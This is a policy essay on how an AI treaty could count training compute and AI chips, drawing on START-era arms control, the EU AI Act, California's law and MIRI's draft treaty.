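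Most of the commissions' work concerned smaller technical matters. Under START, Agreements 36 and 44 changed details of how to destroy a mobile missile, and Agreement 45 changed a limit on launchers at space launch sites, which the treaty allowed the parties to change. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) dealt with demonstrations of equipment for playing back data from missile tests. At later sessions, the commission approved equipment for detecting tampering during inspections and another measuring device for use at submarine bases.

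Under START, Russian inspectors also noticed a dummy of the Poseidon, an old American submarine missile with the same name as the Russian drone, at a museum in Washington. It had been on display since 1980, but the United States had left it off the list of exhibits. The United States promised to correct this minor omission in the next update, according to the US State Department's *Supplemental Documents* (2002).

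A commission worked well for settling such matters because neither side lost anything by being reasonable. It was much less useful when a decision would make one side give up missiles or bombers, as in the Trident dispute. Its meetings were confidential, which made it easier to admit mistakes, but outsiders could seldom tell whether a dispute was close to being resolved.

New START's commission usually met twice a year and kept meeting after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but the meetings stopped during the full-scale war in Ukraine. Russia postponed a session planned for November 2022 in Cairo, and on 21 February 2023 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. New START allowed a country to withdraw with three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. Russia therefore formally remained a party while it stopped allowing inspections and sending most notifications. The United States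 later withheld most of its own notifications.

The commission did not meet again before the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia had said it would stay within the numerical limits, but the United States could no longer use the treaty's procedures to check which missiles had entered or left the Russian count, and Russia could not inspect the converted submarine tubes. Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to hold talks under current conditions, despite Moscow's earlier offer to prolong the limits.

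## Counting training compute

On 24 November 2026, twelve researchers from China, the United States and other countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the US and Chinese governments could check each other's AI commitments. They examine how broad goals for governing AI can become concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary ways of checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and caution that the methods are not equally mature.

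A promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is much closer to a count of reentry vehicles than a promise not to build dangerous AI, which would leave both sides to argue about what is dangerous. An article in War on the Rocks considers a demanding case of this kind, in which China and the United States may not carry out a training run above a set amount of computation unless it is declared in advance and monitored.

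Training compute has drawbacks as a unit. Satellites can't photograph computing operations, and a running total of operations isn't a discrete object like a missile. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Their draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore uses compute as a proxy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a more practical reason. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, although the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy. Developers also have to reserve chips for a large run in advance, so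 they know before training starts roughly how much compute a model will take.

### The standard estimate

Developers often estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP).

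A small model can take more compute to train than a larger one. In the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer trained it on 11 times as much text.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Other models use only some of them. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for any one token. For training on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it counts only the parameters in use, and 3.6 × 10²⁵ if it counts all of them. The first figure is the realistic one, but a treaty that gave the formula without specifying which parameters to count would allow either.

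The formula also leaves out much of what developers do besides the initial training. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model spends another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The developer also uses a model of the same size to write 10 trillion tokens of synthetic (AI-generated) training data, and keeps only the best trillion for the initial training. Writing a token takes only the forward step, so writing all 10 trillion takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

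| What counts | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Also reinforcement learning | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Also the synthetic data that the developer kept | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Also the synthetic data that the developer discarded | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. Whether it exceeds a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP depends entirely on the inclusion rule.

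### Existing and proposed thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider, usually its developer, must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps identify general-purpose models. Here the Commission also considers what a model can do, much as the CFE negotiators put a tank's purpose ahead of its measurements. A model that only plays chess or transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its examples came from universities and other non-commercial researchers, whom it did not think the Act should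 cover.

These obligations have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. In July 2026, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) does not list a change to the 10²⁵ threshold among its effects.

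The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the year's priorities. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but in April the Commission had still not committed to one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

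California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Developers above the threshold must publish safety information and report serious incidents.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues set the ban below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to leave a margin for better training methods. They set the lower threshold at 10²² FLOP, about what 16 Nvidia H100 chips can do in a week, so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.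 As a precedent for a numerical cap, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

| | EU | California | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP |
| Effect | Extra obligations | Extra obligations | Ban above 10²⁴, approval needed above 10²² |
| Later training | Adds to the total if the same provider does it | Adds to the total if the developer does it | Separate limit of 10²³ for each run |
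| Low-precision arithmetic | Counts in full | No discount in the definition | Counts in full |

The example model, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be just above the European threshold, far below the Californian one, and at 11 times the threshold for MIRI's ban.

Only the MIRI draft sets a limit in the arms control sense. In Europe and California, a developer can exceed the threshold by any amount if it accepts the obligations, so a mistake in the count matters less there than under a ban. A treaty that prohibited every new model above 10²⁵ FLOP would need clauses precise enough to work between two governments that do not trust each other.

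### Synthetic data and failed runs

The most basic clause covers what goes into the total:

> A developer counts every operation that changes the model's parameters or produces data for training it, including data that the developer discards.

This is close to the European Commission's interpretation of the AI Act. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Counting only the kept samples would let a developer use almost unlimited compute to improve its data and report very little of it.

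The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data. A developer that downloads such data may not be able to tell it from other public text or find out how much compute went into it. That reason does not apply to a developer that generated the data itself, but the exception seems to cover that developer too. If the developer in the example published its synthetic data, its total would fall from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the European threshold.

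MIRI's draft appears not to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, because it defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and generating text does not change them. The draft partly makes up for this with a list of approved techniques, which inspectors would enforce for all runs above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could therefore forbid a method of generating data even if they could not count the compute it used.

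Two other European exclusions are easier to defend. Compute used to test a finished model for dangerous behaviour does not count, since counting it would give developers a reason to test less. Compute used to train a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning does not count either. This exclusion is less obvious, because the scoring model clearly helps the main model improve, but a developer can use one scoring model to train many others, and counting its compute would mean dividing it among them.

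Failed runs are harder. The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model only through the lessons people learn from it, including experiments in generating data that fail and whose results the developer throws away. This is fair to developers, because an experiment that produced nothing has not made any model more capable. It also avoids discouraging them from stopping a run that is going wrong. Between rival states, however, "failed" is a convenient label. A country could declare that a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP had failed, keep the parameters and continue the training later as if it were starting afresh. The treaty could put the burden on the developer:

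> An abandoned run counts toward the model that replaces it, unless inspectors have confirmed that the developer deleted the abandoned parameters.

START treated empty silos in much the same way. But files are much easier to copy than silos, so inspectors who watched a file being deleted could not be sure that no other copy existed. The clause would work best if inspectors had monitored the computers from the start of the run.

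The total also depends on whether small experiments count. A developer might try 1,000 settings on small models, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP each, to choose the best for a large one. No single trial would need approval under MIRI's draft, but the draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", which are systematic trials of this kind. If inspectors treated the search as one run, it would total 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the draft's threshold for a ban. The Commission would probably treat most of the same work as exploratory research and not count it.

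### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Generating 2 trillion tokens of answers with it takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including these answers, takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Under the Commission's rule, the student's total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the rule counts the compute the teacher used to write the answers but not the compute used to train the teacher. MIRI's definition seems to cover only the student's own training, so the total would be 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold. If both the answers and the teacher's training counted, the total would be about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

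Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would reflect where many of the student's abilities came from. But a company that made 50 students from one teacher would count the same 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP 50 times, although it used that compute only once. A company that used someone else's teacher might not know the figure. Leaving out the teacher is a reasonable simplification for a law that imposes some extra obligations, but it would be a serious gap in a ban, because companies could keep using models above the limit that predate the treaty to train capable students.

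A deeming clause would close the gap without any arithmetic:

> If a developer trains a model on answers that it obtained from a model above the limit, the new model shall be considered above the limit.

As with Russia's sealed missile canisters, nobody would have to establish what was really inside. The clause would treat a few thousand answers the same as 2 trillion tokens, so a workable version would need a minimum share. It would also have to cover only answers that the developer obtained deliberately, because the web contains a lot of AI-generated text and a developer that collects web pages cannot avoid picking some of it up. Inspectors would have to see the training data to apply the clause. MIRI's draft would allow this, under supervision, before they approve a run.

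### Fine-tuning and new models

Developers keep training models after release, and other companies adapt them. The EU has different rules for the two cases. The Commission treats everything the original provider does after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the model's total compute can only grow. A model released below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can cross it a year later.

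If another company modifies the model, the Commission normally regards that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would have treated companies that adapt large models more strictly than those that adapt small ones.

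The duty to notify the European Commission can depend on who does the additional training. Suppose a model's total is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its own provider adds 1.5 × 10²⁴, the total exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold, so the provider must notify the Commission. If an unrelated company adds the same amount, it has used well under a third of the original compute, so it does not become a provider and normally has nothing to notify. This rule suits a law that assigns responsibility among companies, but under a treaty a government could avoid the limit by dividing the training between two companies.

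A company that modifies a model often does not know how much compute was used to train the original. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the Commission replaces the one-third rule with a fixed amount. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company that knew this could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP before becoming a provider, six times as much as one that could not even estimate the figure. The fixed amount is an attributed value, like START's ten warheads per bomber, and uncertainty usually disadvantages the company that wants to make the modification.

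The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts all further training of a model that existed before the treaty as "post-training", which has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. If later training were instead added to the existing total, the ban would prohibit even the smallest adjustment to these models.

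But that limit applies to each run, and the draft does not explicitly add up successive runs on the same model. Eleven runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would come to almost 10²⁴. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later ones, but they would not see runs below 10²² at all, and a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ would add up to nine times the post-training limit. The inspectors' best reply would be that a planned series is a single "computational process" under the draft's definition. It would be simpler to settle the point in the text:

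Later training adds to a model's total, no matter who does it. For a model older than the treaty, the total starts at zero and has a separate limit.

The drawback is that somebody has to track each model's total training compute as it passes between companies, which is hardly possible for a model that anyone can download. The clause would mainly restrain governments and large companies, which can also afford the largest training runs.

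### Number formats

Computers can store a number with more or fewer digits. AI developers once trained mostly with 32-bit numbers, then moved to 16-bit ones, and now also use 8-bit and smaller ones. Operations on shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can usually do more of them per second. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. MIRI's draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

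The draft does not explain how to convert operations from one number format to another. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, as in the draft's measure of chip speed, a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit operations and an 8-bit operation counts as half of one.

| Run | Actual operations | 16-bit equivalent | Count under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 8 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
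| 16-bit numbers | 8 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²³ |
| 8-bit numbers | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

The first and third runs would break the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting each 8-bit operation as half, on the grounds that it does less work, would let developers do nearly twice as much training under the same limit if 8-bit training works almost as well, as they evidently hope. Counting every operation equally avoids this. It leaves a small advantage for 32-bit numbers, since a developer near the limit can use more exact arithmetic without adding to its total. The rule of taking the higher figure removes that advantage too.

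> Each operation counts as one, or as its equivalent in 16-bit operations if that is more.

The treaty should also refer to operations in general, as California's law does by including integer operations. Some of the shortest number formats are integers, and a clause about floating-point operations would arguably not cover calculations that use them.

### Runs split across sites

Counting compute by building would be convenient because inspectors visit buildings, but it would let a developer stay below any limit by spreading training across enough of them. For example, a developer could train a copy of a model at each of four sites, using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP per copy, and average the parameters. No site would exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The European Commission avoids this problem by counting the compute used to produce all the parameters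 that a developer merges into a model.

> Training at several sites counts as one run if the results end up in the same model.

Counting by model is better for a limit on models, but it makes inspectors' work harder. If a run is split evenly across four sites, a team at one site sees only a quarter of it and cannot tell what happened at the other three. Each declaration would have to give the run an identifier and list each site's share, so that inspectors could add up the shares. New START's unique identifiers similarly let inspectors follow a missile between bases. Undeclared sites would remain a problem, and finding them mostly means finding the chips.

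The definition in the War on the Rocks case has a related weakness, because it covers only computation "performed by covered chips". If a developer did half of a run on other chips, that half would not count. The restriction is still useful, because inspectors have little hope of monitoring every processor in a country.

### Estimates and logs

A developer has to declare a training run before it happens, so the first figure is always an estimate. Under the AI Act, a provider must estimate the cumulative training compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total and notify the Commission if it later expects to cross the threshold.

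The Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The model in the example took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an honest provider could report as little as 8.5 × 10²⁴. The uncertainty matters only near the threshold of 10²⁵. If the provider has kept to the margin, a report below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ means the true figure is under the threshold, and a report above about 1.4 × 10²⁵ means it is over. A margin of 30 percent is much looser than the 1 percent expected of plutonium accountants, but a model 20 percent above a compute limit is probably not very different from one just below it, so the larger error does less harm.

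Deliberate understatement is the greater danger between rivals. Inspectors can count a finished model's parameters exactly, but they cannot tell from the model how many tokens its developer used to train it. A developer that reported half the true number would halve the estimate of training compute. Records of what the chips did during the run would be a better basis for the estimate than the developer's report, as would the training data and code, which MIRI's draft requires developers to show before the run starts. Inspectors could also ask for copies of the partly trained model and repeat some training steps to check that the results match.

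All of this exposes valuable secrets, creating the same tradeoff that Coe and Vaynman describe for weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where computers could check sensitive records without revealing them. A June 2026 working paper, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, argues that checking only overall figures, such as a model's total training FLOP, would not be enough. A false total would be easy to declare and hard to disprove without examining the computation behind it.

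The choice resembles the one between START and New START. A treaty could attribute a fixed amount of compute to each model from its size and declared training data, which would be simple but would miss most of the later training. Or it could count what the records show, which is more accurate but depends on access. The two can also work in sequence:

> The developer's estimate counts until inspectors accept a different figure from the records of the run.

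A developer that refused to show its records would have to accept its estimate, however high. The clause would not correct an estimate that was too low, so the treaty would also have to let inspectors demand the records of any run that came close to the limit.

### Presumptions and deeming clauses

The EU's 10²⁵ threshold looks like one of START's "shall be considered" clauses, but a provider can contest it with evidence that its model, despite the compute, is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof and has to meet its obligations while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the model loses its systemic-risk status, but the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change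 substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. New START had no comparable way to extend its limits to Russia's Poseidon and Burevestnik.

Both exceptions depend on an authority that can decide a disputed case, subject to review by the EU's courts. The United States and China have no such authority above them. If each could argue that its own model was harmless despite exceeding the limit, the training run would probably end before the dispute was settled. A treaty between them would therefore need deeming clauses that allow no rebuttal where European law can use rebuttable presumptions.

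Under MIRI's draft treaty, any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended, which they could not do anyway. But the gravest accusation in the treaty would apply to every excess, including one caused by a faulty estimate. Under START, an empty silo that counted as loaded used up a few places under its owner's limit. In MIRI's draft, a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, and the other parties could respond with measures that go well beyond sanctions. A milder clause could treat the run as a violation without assuming anything about its purpose.

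## Counting chips and attributing compute to them

To hide a training run, a government has to hide the chips that perform it, so a treaty could count chips instead of operations. START counted launchers and attributed warheads to them. An AI treaty could similarly attribute to each chip the number of operations it can perform in a month.

Chips are discrete objects with serial numbers, and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Unlike a missile silo, however, a chip can be moved in a suitcase and will work just as well in another building.

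### What counts as an AI chip

The United States already has a working definition, which its Bureau of Industry and Security wrote for export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) rates each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The TPP formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840.

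Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second both have a TPP of 4,800. If a chip can use several formats, its TPP is the highest result among them.

In the February 2025 text, a chip needs a licence for export to any country if its TPP is 4,800 or more. It also needs one if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 and an area of 700 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it needs a licence for any country. A chip with the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of about 5.88 and needs a licence only for certain countries, including China. The density test presumably exists to stop buyers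 from replacing one large chip with several small, efficient ones.

Whether the rule covers a chip also depends on its intended use. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. This benefits people who buy chips for video games, but it makes a chip's status depend partly on how its maker markets it.

The formula uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) added a check for some sales to China. It lets exporters apply for case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided that an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment. The exporter must also show that the total TPP of a product it sends to China is at most half the total it has shipped to American customers.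 Chips of the same product have the same TPP, so the cap is one chip for China for every two shipped to American customers.

In the MIRI draft treaty, Scher and colleagues measure chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's TPP by 15,840. A chip at the export threshold of 4,800 counts as 0.3, and one at 21,000 counts as 1.3. The unit ignores memory, which limits how much of its speed a chip can use in practice. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed, but American officials evidently thought it important enough to limit separately.

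### Type lists and formulas

An inspector in a data centre can't see a chip's TPP. A list of types like the CFE Treaty's would give the H100 a value of 1 and every other model its own value, so inspectors would only have to identify the model. But the list would go out of date whenever a manufacturer brought out a new chip, and the country that makes the chip would have a reason to delay listing it.

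A formula covers a new chip immediately, but if the formula has a threshold, companies can design chips that fall just below it. Adding up H100-equivalents largely avoids this problem, because a chip with a TPP of 4,799 still adds 0.3 to its owner's total.

The two methods work best together. The parties could use the formula to set the values on the list, and a deeming clause could cover the gaps:

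> A listed chip counts at its listed value. An unlisted AI chip counts at the value of the highest-rated chip on the list until its maker shows that it is slower.

American export law already contains a presumption of this kind. A factory that makes advanced processors must presume that each one is a controlled data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption with a datasheet from an approved designer or, depending on who packages the chip and where, with a statement that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the chip's area by the most that its process can fit into a square millimetre. The estimate may far exceed the true number, but no greater precision is needed if it is below 30 billion.

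### Clusters and megawatts

A single chip can't train an advanced model in any useful time, so the MIRI draft regulates clusters. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of chips with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents (a TPP of 253,440). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and so exempt, but adding a third in the same building brings all 24 chips under the treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website If Anyone Builds It, acknowledges in a footnote that 16 is twice the number the accompanying book had called clearly safe.

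Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together. The 25-gigabit figure is above the speed of internet connections outside data centres, so the rule should not cover hobbyists. A determined government could put 16 chips in each of 20 buildings and link them more slowly. The draft forbids this through both the third test and a ban on splitting clusters to avoid the rule, but an inspector can't apply either provision without knowing about the 20 buildings.

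Other proposals set their limits much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, two of which limit the speed of a cluster in FLOP per second. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for clusters above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) and ban those above 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s). Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher.

A treaty could also count megawatts. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts. Electricity is easier to observe than chips, because a large site needs a substantial grid connection and has to get rid of the heat. But the electricity may not be used for AI. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and from a distance their steady demand looks much like that of an AI data centre. A limit in megawatts would also loosen as chips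 became more efficient. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt site could hold 20,000 H100-equivalents without any change in its count. Power is more useful as a cross-check on declared chip counts. If a site declared 5,000 H100s but drew 10 megawatts, about twice what those chips need, its operator would have to explain the difference.

### Attributing compute to a chip

Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days at full speed. A real training run might reach 40 percent of that, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty could attribute the peak figure to every chip, attribute a fixed share of it, such as 40 percent, or use the owner's logs to find out what the chips did.

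The table compares these rules for three sites with 10,000 chips each over 30 days. The third site only answers users' questions, so it does no training.

| Site | Peak for every chip | Fixed 40 percent | Training shown by honest logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains at 50 percent of peak | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Trains at 40 percent of peak | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Only answers questions | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0 |

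Attributing peak compute to every chip requires only an inventory, so a country has to reveal only how many chips of each type it has and where they are. This rule overcounts for everyone, and most of all for companies that use their chips to run finished models. A country with a large AI industry that does little training would use up its allowance on work the treaty was never meant to restrict.

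A peak rule should use the chip's speed in its fastest format for training, because the peak for a slower format is not a safe upper bound. An H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Ten thousand of them training in that format at 60 percent of full speed would perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, more than the supposed maximum in the table. Using the 8-bit peak would raise that maximum to about 5.1 × 10²⁵.

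A fixed discount requires no more disclosure than counting chips at their peak, and it comes closer to what a typical training run achieves. But it undercounts the most skilful developers, who would be of most concern under a treaty. The first site in the table performs 30 percent more training than the rule attributes to it (about 25 percent before rounding), and its operator could widen the gap by improving the software.

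Unfalsified logs don't overstate how much compute a company used. They can also reveal when a company trained a model, how large the model was and which customers rented the chips. A cloud company could disclose less by letting auditors see only how much capacity it supplied to each customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses such audits, which nobody yet uses to enforce export controls. The audits would show which customers had enough capacity to train a large model, but not whether they trained one.

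The most promising rule combines the inventory with the logs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call it compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the owner then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. As a treaty clause, it might read:

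> Every chip-hour counts as training at peak speed unless the owner has shown that the chip was doing something else.

An owner could then choose how much to reveal, and any chip-hours it left unexplained would count against its allowance. But at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one chip-hour is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so 278,000 unexplained chip-hours are enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days and would have to explain 96 percent of them to stay below that level. Over a year, it would have to explain 99.7 percent.

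Plutonium plants have the same difficulty. If this site's records were uncertain by 1 percent, a year's unexplained chip-hours could amount to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the limit. Accounting for compute has one advantage, because a few idle minutes on thousands of different chips would be hard to combine into a training run, whereas stolen grams of plutonium can be accumulated.

Hardware restrictions could reduce the number of hours that need explaining. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside the group and an outside connection that is fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for joining a large training run. The treaty would still need to attribute some training compute to such a group, because 128 chips, each running at 40 percent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about seven and a half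 months.

### A significant quantity of compute

The IAEA has separate figures for the significant quantity and for how quickly inspectors should detect its loss. For chips the two are tied together, because a small cluster can do the work of a large one if it has longer. At 40 percent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one chip performs 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes

chips × days ≈ 29,000

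Sixteen chips would need about five years, which is the main reason the MIRI draft can leave clusters of that size alone. However, the draft's own calculation, by Scher and colleagues, gives only two years for 16 H100s, assuming 8-bit numbers and chips running at 50 percent of their peak.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
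| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | Almost nothing |
| 100 | 9½ months | 79 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months | Large cooling plant on a small building |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | A site that is difficult to conceal |

The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody has tried to hide them. Such a site fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs the kind of cooling normally found on much larger buildings. An experimental program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and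 Barten can't rule out that a government could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if it tried.

The less often inspectors look, the smaller the clusters they have to find. The MIRI draft requires each country to update its register of clusters every 90 days. If chips disappeared the day after an update, about 320 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP before the next one. At the higher chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, 130 would be enough. Allowing another month for governments to react lowers the number to about 100. A reasonable significant quantity for this treaty would therefore be 100 H100-equivalents, with a goal of detecting their loss within 90 days.

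A treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP requires the parties to keep track of nearly every chip, because satellites are a hundred times too coarse to monitor it. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to monitor, because its significant quantity would be 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the size at which outsiders can begin to find a site.

Nobody tracks the owner and location of every advanced AI chip today. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres of only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could find the owners of many of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and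 2025. If each was as fast as an H100, that is 4,500 significant quantities of 100 H100s each.

A government could also write off working chips as broken, since some chips fail through ordinary wear. A study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing centre, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would discard 450 a year, more than four significant quantities. The MIRI draft therefore counts broken chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction.

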